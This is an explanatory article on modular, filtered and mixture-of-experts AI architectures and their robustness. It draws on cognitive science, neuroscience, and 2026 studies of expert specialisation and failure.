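# Modular and filtered architectures as design principles for robust artificial intelligence

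## What modular and filtered designs are, and why they might be robust

A modular artificial intelligence (AI) system has parts that each do a limited job and exchange little information. Many also contain filters, which let some information reach a part and block the rest. Engineers have long designed software and hardware this way, and psychologists have described the mind in similar terms. The alternative is a monolithic network, a single neural network with no built-in division into modules. Much of the interest in modules comes from the hope that they make a system robust, meaning that it keeps performing when something goes wrong. Whether they do depends a good deal on what goes wrong and on whether the division suits the task.

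A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its smallest elements are units, which multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and put the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Units form layers, and each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Training uses a procedure called gradient descent, which runs the network on examples, measures its error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. Nearly all language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer first mixes some information from other tokens into every token's list, a step called attention, and then puts each list separately through a small network.

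A symbolic program applies human-readable rules to explicit items, such as "x > 3" or "Anna is Ben's mother". Tax calculators and proof checkers are symbolic programs. They apply their rules exactly but cannot handle cases that the rules do not cover. Some modular systems combine the two kinds.

### Three principles and a formula

Functional specialisation means that different parts do different jobs, and the test for it is to disable a part and see what fails. Filtering means that each part receives only some of the available information. Selective integration means that the system chooses what to share when it combines its modules' outputs. A design can adopt one of these principles without the others. For example, a spam filter in front of an ordinary network blocks some input, but the network may have no specialised parts.

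Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on modularity in AI, neuroscience and engineering, gives the general form in one line:

f(x) = g(r(x))

Here x is the input and f(x) is the system's output. The router r selects which of the available modules m₁, m₂, … will process x. The function g combines their outputs, often as a weighted sum in which each active module's output mⱼ(x) has weight αⱼ.

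Hard routing turns each module on or off, while soft routing runs every module and weights their outputs. Suppose three modules return 10, 20 and 90 for some input, and the router gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Soft routing yields 7 + 4 + 9 = 20. Hard routing that keeps only the top module yields 10. If the third module is broken and its 90 is meaningless, it still contributes nearly half of the soft system's answer, but nothing to the hard system's. However, if the third module was right and the router weighted the modules wrongly, the hard system discards the correct answer, while the soft system still gives it some weight.

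Hard routing saves computation because only the selected modules run. It is harder to train, since gradient descent relies on small changes in a weight causing small changes in the output, and switching between modules can change the output abruptly. Salatiello lists reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), evolutionary search and randomised switches among the ways to address this. Soft routing can be trained with ordinary gradient descent, but it runs every module on every input.

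Almost any network fits the formula if layers or single units count as modules, and Salatiello does count them, under the name of implicit modularity. On the stricter usage, a module must also exchange little information with the rest of the network, so a plain stack of layers is monolithic because each layer passes its whole output to the next. The formula by itself therefore does little to distinguish modular designs from monolithic ones. They differ mainly in how much they limit what passes between their parts.

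### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known argument for building things from parts is Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Hora and Tempus both make watches with about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch as one long assembly, which falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, and an interruption makes him lose only the one he is working on.

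If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Tempus finishes a watch only by adding 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 44 in a million by Simon's reckoning. Hora finishes any one assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine in ten. Simon multiplied three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies (1/111), Tempus loses about 100 parts at each interruption while Hora loses about five (20), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes (20,000). The product is roughly 4,000, which is how many times as long Tempus takes to make a watch.

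That calculation somewhat favors Hora because it counts five parts per attempt, when most of his attempts succeed and use all ten. On the same assumptions, the exact expected number of additions is (0.99⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1)/0.01, about 2.3 million, for Tempus, and 111 × (0.99⁻¹⁰ − 1)/0.01, about 1,170, for Hora. The ratio is close to 2,000, and the difference does not affect Simon's argument.

Hora's advantage depends on the rate of interruption. At one interruption per thousand additions, the same formulas give about 1,720 additions for Tempus and 1,120 for Hora, so Hora's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.5. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, since he makes 1,110 additions to Tempus's 1,000. His method adds 11% more work in that case, but it keeps him in business when interruptions are frequent.

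The parable also assumes that a watch divides into subassemblies that hold together, as Simon knew. He wrote that the time a complex form needs to evolve biologically depends critically on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. He told readers not to take the numerical estimate seriously for biological evolution, where he suspected it understated the advantage.

### Modules and filters in theories of the mind

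The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its best-known psychological meaning in a 1983 book. He listed nine marks of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter, but treated only informational encapsulation as more or less essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that an encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines, one with arrowheads turned inwards and one with them turned outwards, still look unequal even after the viewer has measured them.

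Encapsulation is the most rigid form of filtering. As the illusion shows, it prevents a viewer's hopes and beliefs from corrupting the visual estimate, but also from correcting it. Fodor claimed only that perception and language are modular, and held that reasoning and belief formation are not. There is evidence against even this limited claim. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, so hearing affects vision. And when a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners fill in "wheel" if the sentence mentions an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that context affects speech perception.

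Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, carried the division much further. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the whole mind as a society of agents, each about as simple as a subroutine. Groups of agents form agencies, which do things that no member could do alone. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory back to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well by itself. For example, it could rarely make out a shape from vision alone and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

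This is nearly the opposite of Fodor's lesson. Minsky's parts were specialists, but the vision program mostly failed when it was sealed off from everything else. To decide which agents should act, Minsky proposed the K-line, an agent that switches on a set of other agents that proved useful on an earlier problem. It resembles the router r in the formula. The theory has been more a source of ideas than a tested design. As Singh noted, few people have tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments.

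The idea of a filter came from experiments on attention. The textbook chapter *Concepts and Models of Selective Attention* describes one in which people heard different digits in their two ears at the same time. They nearly always recalled all the digits from one ear and then all those from the other, and they did worse when asked to recall them pair by pair. Donald Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958) accounted for such results with a channel of limited capacity and a filter in front of it. The filter selects events that share a physical feature, such as pitch, loudness or location. A temporary store can hold other signals, but only for seconds, and shifting the filter from one class of events to another also takes time.

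Broadbent considered the filter necessary because a channel that cannot carry everything needs some means of selection. AI designers often work with computers that may be able to process the whole input, in which case a filter is worth adding only if it improves the result.

### A filter in the thalamus

Neuroscientists have since found circuitry that does something close to what Broadbent described. Signals from the eyes and ears pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and a thin shell of inhibitory cells, the thalamic reticular nucleus, surrounds the thalamus. In *Thalamic control of sensory selection in divided attention*, Wimmer, Schmitt and colleagues (2015) trained mice to choose between a light and a sound that gave conflicting directions to a reward. A burst of noise at the start of each trial signalled which to follow. The team had made certain brain cells sensitive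 to light so that they could disturb a chosen region for a fraction of a second.

Disrupting the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, impaired performance only while the mouse was waiting for the stimuli. Disrupting the visual cortex impaired performance only once the stimuli had appeared, even in a task without a competing sound. The visual cortex was therefore an unlikely place for the selection, and the reticular cells were a better candidate. Across 138 reticular cells connected to the visual part of the thalamus, firing fell when the mouse had to follow the light and rose when it had to follow the sound, and this pattern disappeared when the team disrupted the prefrontal cortex. Driving these cells made the mice worse at following the light, while silencing them made the mice worse at following the sound, presumably because unwanted visual signals got through.

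Wimmer and colleagues found that dividing attention in this way made the mice less sensitive to light. The mice needed a brighter light when either vision or hearing might be relevant than when the task involved only vision, even on trials where the team left out the sound.

Quanta Magazine's *To Pay Attention, the Brain Uses Filters, Not a Spotlight* reports that later work from the same laboratory traced the command from the prefrontal cortex through the basal ganglia, an old structure usually associated with movement, to the reticular cells. The same circuit suppresses background noise within hearing. The title's contrast between filters and a spotlight is too sharp, because in the 2015 experiment the reticular cells also became less active when vision was needed, so the circuit strengthened the signal as well as weakening it. The article also warns that the discarded input may turn out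 to matter. Ian Fiebelkorn, a neuroscientist at Princeton, found that the focus of attention weakens about four times a second, and the article describes this as a possible safeguard because it gives other stimuli a brief chance to get through.

Nobody has settled how much of attention works this way. Zhang and Zagha (2023), in *Motor cortex gates distractor stimulus encoding in sensory cortex*, found that the motor cortex of mice limits how far signals from distracting whisker touches spread within the sensory cortex, which places some of the filtering after the thalamus. *Broadband high-frequency activity initializes distractor suppression* reports signs that the brain at least partly processes a distractor before suppressing it. *Lateral Propagation from Sensory Cortex Provides Differential Gain for Sensory Selection* lists gating in the thalamus as one of several candidate mechanisms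 and describes the matter as "heavily debated". It is safe to conclude that the brain's attention works partly by suppressing irrelevant input, and that some of this suppression happens early.

### Structure, function and origin

People call a system modular because of two different properties. Structural modularity means dense connections within parts and sparse connections between them, which a wiring diagram can show. Functional specialisation means that a part does a particular job, which becomes apparent only when the part stops working. The classic evidence comes from brain injuries, some of which destroy the ability to recognise faces or perceive motion but leave other abilities largely intact. Either property can occur without the other, since a well-separated part may do the same job as its neighbour, and a specialised ability may depend on wiring that serves other abilities too.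 Psychologists have badly confused the two. *Modularity in Cognition* argues that critics of modular theories fail to engage with functional specialisation, the main reason evolutionary psychologists talked about modules at all. The corresponding mistake in AI is to treat a diagram with labelled boxes as proof of what each box does after training.

Modules also differ in where they come from. Designers impose some, as in a mixture of experts, a network layer with many small subnetworks (experts), of which a router activates a few for each token. Others emerge in training without being planned, such as induction heads, small circuits in language models that help to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Imposing modules on a network does not guarantee that they will specialise. Salatiello, who advocates modular design, reports that when the structure of a task is unknown, modular networks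 often do not specialise and show no consistent gain.

### Four senses of robustness

Robustness means keeping performance under stress, and the stress can be changed data, irrelevant input, damage to a part, or hostile input.

Data has changed when inputs differ systematically from those in training, and performing well on such inputs is called out-of-distribution generalisation. An important special case is compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar elements. For example, a network that has seen white spheres and red cubes correctly labels a white cube. Irrelevant input has no bearing on the task, like the sound on a trial where the mouse should follow the light. Damage means that some part of the system breaks or produces useless output. Hostile input is designed to make the system fail.

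A design can help with one of these and hurt another. A filter that removes the background from photographs before they reach a classifier protects against irrelevant scenery, but it becomes a handicap if the data changes so that the background is the best clue. Specialised modules confine damage, as in the patient who no longer recognises faces but still sees colour and movement. However, the loss of that one ability can be severe because no other part does the same job, whereas a network that spreads each ability over many units might lose a little of everything. The router is another weak point, because if it fails, the system can give wrong answers even when every module works.

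Filters that select input by surface features are especially vulnerable to hostile input. A filter like Broadbent's selects sounds by pitch or direction, regardless of their content. This works in a noisy room but gives very little protection against an adversary who knows the rule, because producing the right pitch is easy.

### The argument for building modules in

The strongest general reason to impose modules is that each can be given only the information relevant to its job, which Salatiello, following earlier work by Josh Merel and colleagues, calls information factorisation. If a module receives the input x only through a fixed filter P, its output is m(Px), and any change to x that P removes leaves the output unchanged. This holds for every setting of the module's weights, so training cannot undo it. A monolithic network has to learn from examples to ignore the same information. It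 may learn this imperfectly, or come to rely on the information because it happened to predict the right answer in the training data.

The guarantee concerns irrelevant input and has two conditions. First, P must keep everything the job requires, because a module cannot recover from its own input what P has dropped. Second, P must stay fixed. If the system computes its filter from the input, as a learned router does, a change in the input can change the filter, and an attacker can design inputs to do this.

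Splitting a problem can also allow a much smaller network to solve it, provided that the problem does divide into parts. Salatiello cites a result by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues (2017) on functions that combine eight variables in a tree, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, then as two halves. To approximate such a function to within an error ε, a network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−8/m) units, where m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network that follows the tree needs on the order of 7ε^(−2/m). With m = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the single-layer network needs 10,000 units and the deep one needs 70. This saving depends on a match between structure and task, because the network's wiring must contain the function's tree, and an ordinary deep network can contain it just as a modular one can.

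Salatiello's appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem is weaker. David Wolpert, later with William Macready, proved versions of the theorem in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counting equally. For yes-or-no questions, any prediction about an unseen case is right in exactly half of the possible problems, so every method averages 50%. Salatiello infers that good built-in assumptions must be specific to a problem, and from this that researchers should build problem-specific modules instead of monolithic networks. The first inference is fair, but the second does not follow, because a monolithic network can also be tailored to its problem. A set of modules with a router and a combiner is still one learning method, f(x) = g(r(x)), and it also averages 50% over all possible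 problems.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer any structure without an assumption about which problems actually occur. The assumption that would favour modules is that real tasks consist of parts that recur in new combinations. Simon thought that complexity frequently takes this form, but this is an empirical claim that may hold in one domain and fail in another. The theorem also does not count against the computer scientist Rich Sutton's view that general methods with more computation outdo built-in structure, since a large general network may do well on the problems that actually occur.

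Simulations of evolution, which Salatiello also reviews, give the assumption some support. Networks became modular when their goals kept changing but the sub-goals stayed the same, and they then adapted faster to new goals. But networks also became modular in an unchanging environment when connections were penalized. If brains are modular largely because it reduces wiring, their modularity is weaker evidence that modules make a system robust.

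## Routing each input to specialised experts

The mixture of experts is the most common form of built-in modularity in today's language models. The designer sets the number of experts and how the router works, and training determines what each expert does. People usually choose this design to save computation, since a model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one token. Researchers still disagree about whether the experts become specialised, and the evidence that specialised experts make a model robust is mixed.

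### From whole models to single layers

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. In the early versions, the mixture was the whole model. Every expert ran on every input, and a gating network weighted their outputs. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues turned the mixture into a layer and stacked two of these layers in a network. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) made the layer sparse in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Their layer had up to thousands of experts, but only a handful ran on each word.

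Their experiments help to separate the effect of dividing a layer from the effect of enlarging it. They trained language models on news text, using about the same computation per word for each, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between (lower is better). A model with one wide expert reached 46.1, and a model with four experts, all always active, reached 45.0. With 256 experts, four of them active at a time, perplexity fell to 35.7. Dividing the layer therefore did little by itself, and nearly all the gain came from extra weights that added almost nothing to the computation.

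Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the layer by sending each token to a single expert, and built transformers with up to a trillion weights. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, examined three current models with mixture-of-experts layers: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Moonshot's Kimi-VL and Google's Gemma 4. The version of Gemma 4 they examined has 26 billion weights and uses about 4 billion for each token.

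### One layer, step by step

In these transformers, the experts replace the small network that processes each token's list of numbers after attention. Call that list x. The router is usually a single table of weights with one row per expert, and multiplying row i by x gives a score hᵢ for expert i. A function called softmax turns the N scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + … + exp(h_N))

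The layer picks the k experts with the largest pᵢ, runs them on x, and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), weighted by the same numbers:

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

The model then adds y to x and passes the result to the next layer.

Suppose x is the list (1, 2), there are four experts, and k = 2. If the router's rows are (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1), the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and softmax converts them to 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Only experts 1 and 2 run. If expert 1 returns (3, 0) and expert 2 returns (1, 4), the layer's output is 0.644 × (3, 0) + 0.237 × (1, 4), or about (2.17, 0.95). Shazeer and colleagues instead discarded the two lower scores before applying softmax. The remaining weights then add up to 1 (0.731 and 0.269), and the output is (2.46, 1.08).

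Gradient descent can train the router because the pᵢ multiply the experts' outputs. If giving expert 1 a larger share would have reduced the error, training raises its score for similar tokens. Experts 3 and 4 did not run on this token, so they receive no gradient from it. As with any hard routing, the output can jump when a small change in x alters the choice of experts. Shazeer and colleagues called such discontinuities "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause problems in practice.

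*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) introduced two changes that many later models share. The first was to add shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. They hold common knowledge that each routed expert would otherwise have to learn separately. In the example, a shared expert that returns (1, 1) would change the output from (2.17, 0.95) to (3.17, 1.95). The second change was to split the experts into smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them. With 16 experts and k = 2, there are 120 possible pairs. With 64 experts of a quarter the size and k = 8, there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations, and the experts use the same amount of compute.

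Experts are modules only in a limited sense. The router filters which tokens reach an expert, but the expert receives the whole list of numbers representing each token, and attention has already mixed information from other tokens into that list. The expert's output then goes into a list that every later layer uses. A mixture of experts therefore does not guarantee, as a fixed filter does, that irrelevant input is kept out.

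### Why the load needs balancing

A router trained only to reduce the model's error tends to overuse a few experts. Experts that happen to get more tokens at the start receive more training and improve faster, so the router sends them still more tokens, while the rest hardly learn. Shazeer and colleagues measured this in their model with 256 experts. Without a penalty for imbalance, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. With the penalty, the busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity fell to about 35.6.

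The penalty now in common use, in the form given by Fedus and colleagues, is

loss = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

For a batch of tokens, fᵢ is the fraction that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that it assigns to that expert. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.01 in their models. With four experts and perfectly even routing, every f and P is 0.25, and the penalty before scaling by α is 4 × (4 × 0.0625) = 1. If expert 1 gets 70% of the tokens and of the probability, and the others get 10% each, it rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Because fᵢ comes from counting tokens, gradient descent can act only on Pᵢ. The penalty on Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so training pushes probability away from the busiest experts most strongly.

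Dai and colleagues found that too strong a penalty makes the model worse, because it overrides the router's basis for choosing an expert. The review *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that later DeepSeek models balance the load with a separate bias for each expert. Raising an underused expert's bias makes the router choose that expert more often.

Routing does not always collapse onto a few experts without the penalty. In *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021), two Switch Transformers trained without it had an imbalance of only about 10%. However, their routing was close to random with or without the penalty, so training had little preference for particular experts to reinforce.

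Balancing can also work against specialisation. If a batch contains only a few documents, all about medicine, balancing the load within that batch spreads medical tokens over all the experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that small batches separate related material in this way. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an experiment by Zihan Qiu and colleagues in which models balanced over small batches used the same experts whatever the topic.

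### What ordinary experts specialise in

Researchers have mostly failed to find experts in ordinary models that specialise in subjects such as medicine or computer code, although the name suggests that kind of specialisation. Several studies from 2026 offer competing accounts of what the experts do instead.

One account is that experts respond to kinds of words. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) clustered the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents by the experts that a standard model preferred for them. The clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, and the tokens of a single document were scattered across many clusters. Marsili and colleagues found much the same for text in models that process both text and images. The lists of numbers that the router receives for text tokens grouped more clearly by part of speech than by subject. Those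 for image patches grouped more clearly by subject, with medical, mathematical and satellite images forming distinct groups. Some experts also favour a particular language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the model's internal state and had a language model write a one-sentence description of its role. Using this description, a second language model was usually good at telling passages where the expert was active from passages where it was not. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX,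 and another continues the endings of chemical names. The team also wrote sentences designed to trigger particular experts. In most cases the targeted expert was among the eight that did most to promote the expected word, whereas the router did not select it at all for 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

Lasy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most experts cover many unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a token's list of numbers into many narrow features, such as a particular topic or grammatical construction. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features of an expert with a single subject would fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them across about 16.6. The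 actual average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so an expert's features are somewhat related. Lasy and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is efficient because subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

Both teams examined OLMoE, so differences in their methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues chose the passages in which an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues examined what makes the router select an expert, even for tokens to which it adds little. An expert could easily have one recognisable main task and many minor ones.

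Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that people can make much sense of the patterns. The router only multiplies x by fixed weights, so tokens with similar values of x must get similar scores, which the team confirmed in five models. They conclude that specialisation comes from how the model represents text, not from the router. Models use different experts for mathematics datasets than for general web text, as one would expect, but the pattern does not hold for individual problems. The team took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used most when processing them. Solutions to the same problem by two different language models shared only about 60% of those experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model.

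The title of that paper is stronger than its argument supports. If a model represents medical tokens similarly, its router will send them to similar experts, and those experts will be trained more on medicine. The geometry of the representations then explains how real specialisation arises. The results on individual problems are better evidence against inferring an expert's function from its routing, since the style of a solution seems to affect the choice of experts at least as much as its content.

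Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual units within the experts of six models. They selected the 6.25% of units in each layer that contributed most on a given kind of text, such as code or medical questions. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these units, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Specialised units therefore exist, but they sit in experts that also serve other subjects. These units are concentrated in a minority of experts. For each kind of text, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the units that were important for that kind alone. This explains the conflicting reports, because an expert can have many units specialised for one subject and still serve others.

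Testing for functional specialisation means removing an expert and seeing what fails, but most of these studies measure only which tokens an expert receives or what it contributes. Wang, Bhagia and Min came closest to this test. For a given subject, they kept the 32 of 128 experts in each layer that a standard model used most and removed the rest. Accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, so the model had needed many of the experts it used less.

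### Experts grouped by document

One way to obtain subject specialists is to assign the subjects in advance. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX, 2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) divide the training data into predefined domains such as mathematics and code, train separate experts on each, and merge them into one mixture of experts. The experts for a domain can then work without the others. Wang, Bhagia and Min, two of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, object that this requires domain labels for the whole training corpus, which are hard to obtain and often ambiguous. A fixed list of domains also makes the model harder to adapt to new domains. They add that it limits overall performance, but their main experiments include neither system, so the size of this effect is unknown.

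EMO, their own method, uses no labels. It relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject, and it makes each document use a limited pool of experts during training. Let pₜ be the router's probabilities for token t, T the number of tokens in the document and d the size of the pool. The pool D consists of the d routed experts with the highest average probability over the document:

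D = Top-d of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside D to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), where i is in D and the sum runs over all j in D

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest probabilities in p̂ₜ. For example, with four experts and k = 1, a token with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 2. If the document's pool contains only experts 1 and 3, their probabilities are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4, and the token goes to expert 1. When d equals k, all tokens in a document must use the same experts. EMO is an ordinary mixture of experts when d equals the number of routed experts.

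A pool concentrates a document's tokens on a few experts, but a balancing penalty computed over only a few documents discourages this, and training with such a penalty was unstable. The team therefore measured the load across all the processors training the model in parallel, and so over many more documents. Different documents can then use different experts while the overall load stays even.

The pool size used in training also affected how well the model performed with other numbers of experts. In a smaller trial, a model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, when it ran with 32 experts. It scored only 29.6% with eight and, more surprisingly, 33.6% with all 128. The final version draws the pool size d at random for each document, anywhere from k to the full number of routed experts. In the trial, this raised the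 scores to 37.0% with 32 experts, 33.7% with eight and 38.1% with all 128.

The main EMO model has 14 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active for each token, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active at a time. For comparison, the team trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, the two models scored as follows, in percent:

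| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five text-generation tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe this as matching the standard model, which is a little generous, since EMO trails it by 0.8 to 1.9 points on four of the five lines.

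EMO's advantage over the standard model appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject, the team ranked the experts by their average routing probability on a few sample questions and deleted the lowest-ranked ones from every layer. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5% left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point drop there would leave the standard model close to chance. The experts' specialisms also differed between the two models. When the team repeated its clustering of tokens on EMO, the clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, film and music reviews, and US politics.

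These results depend on the questions having a definite subject. MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have an "other" category for miscellaneous questions, which the team left out of the averages. On these questions, small subsets of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch, as one would expect if each subset lacked the knowledge stored in other parts of the model.

Training with pools from the beginning may not be necessary. The team also took the standard model after its 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only for a final 50 billion. With a quarter of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.3% with all its experts and 41.4% for the equivalent subset of EMO. Full training with pools was better, but the short final phase gave much of the benefit.

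### What happens when experts fail

EMO shows that a model can still perform well on one subject after losing most of its experts, if someone chooses which ones to keep. Accidental damage does more harm. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept experts at random, performance fell quickly to the level of guessing as they kept fewer.

Large models spread their experts over many processors, and when a processor fails, the system loses the experts on it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 with some experts disabled and found that losing up to 1 in 32 had minimal effect on accuracy. A system that divides its experts among 32 or more processors could therefore keep running without the lost experts when one processor fails. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) rejects this option on the grounds that such a system is no longer running the intended model, and describes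 a way to restore the experts, for instance by copying them from other processors. The two positions are compatible, since average accuracy can stay nearly the same while some answers change. Operators may be able to delay restoring the experts if they only need good average performance, but not if they need identical behaviour.

The average also hides large differences between experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies particular experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 whose removal leads to repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. Their locations hardly change across inputs such as mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, so they seem to do something needed for every subject.

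Shared experts have the same weakness by design. Dai and colleagues tested a model with 2 billion weights and 64 experts in each layer. They disabled the one shared expert in each layer and activated an extra routed expert in its place. The model's prediction error on a large mixed collection of text, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 1.808 to 2.414. A monolithic model with a tenth as many weights had a lower error, 2.060.

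Specialisation makes a model less robust when parts fail. Dai and colleagues compared their model with an older design that had fewer, larger experts and the same initial error. They blocked the experts that the router ranked highest for each token, so the router had to use the next-ranked ones. The error rose faster in their own model. They took this as a good sign, because it meant that the experts duplicated less of each other's knowledge. Engineers can make up for the lost robustness by storing spare copies of the experts, which takes more memory but keeps the specialisation intact.

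Removing experts can also seem harmless if the model is tested only on prompts. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model's error in predicting the text of prompts rose by less than 10%, but its error on text that included the answers rose substantially. In those layers, unrelated prompts had activated nearly identical experts, and the selection of experts differed only once the model began to write.

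The evidence so far concerns damage. There is much less evidence about changed data, but the same team found that when they shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary texts, the highest probability the router gave to any expert was lower than for the original texts. A monitoring program could use this drop as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. The layer itself does not use it, because it always runs the k experts with the highest scores, whether or not any of them suits the token.

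## Specialised parts that emerge and parts assigned by designers

Training can make some units of a monolithic network specialise, even though the network has no clear internal boundaries. A mixture of experts has such boundaries, but training usually still determines what each expert does. Designers can instead decide in advance what each part will do. This has brought little gain in average performance so far. Its main benefit is that a developer can remove a part and have a good idea of what the network has lost.

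### Specialised units in monolithic models

The human brain uses largely different networks for language, formal reasoning (such as mathematics), social reasoning (about other people) and physical reasoning (about physical objects). In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in six monolithic language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning, eight in language, and nine each in physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In another, the question is how Ali feels after "Ali just won the competition" or "Ali just lost the competition".

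To find out whether a unit matters for a task, a researcher can run the first problem, give the unit the activity it has on the second, and see how far the answer shifts. Doing this separately for each of the millions of units in a large model would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

attribution of unit i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the unit's activity on the original problem and zᵢ′ its activity on the altered one. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the unit's activity. Suppose a unit has an activity of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and each increase of 1 raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A unit whose activity differs by the same amount but has no influence on the verb has an attribution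 of 0.

For each task, the team listed the 0.1% of units with the highest attributions, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Attribution patching is an approximation, so the team also intervened directly. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activity of the top units for another task with what it would have been on the altered problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

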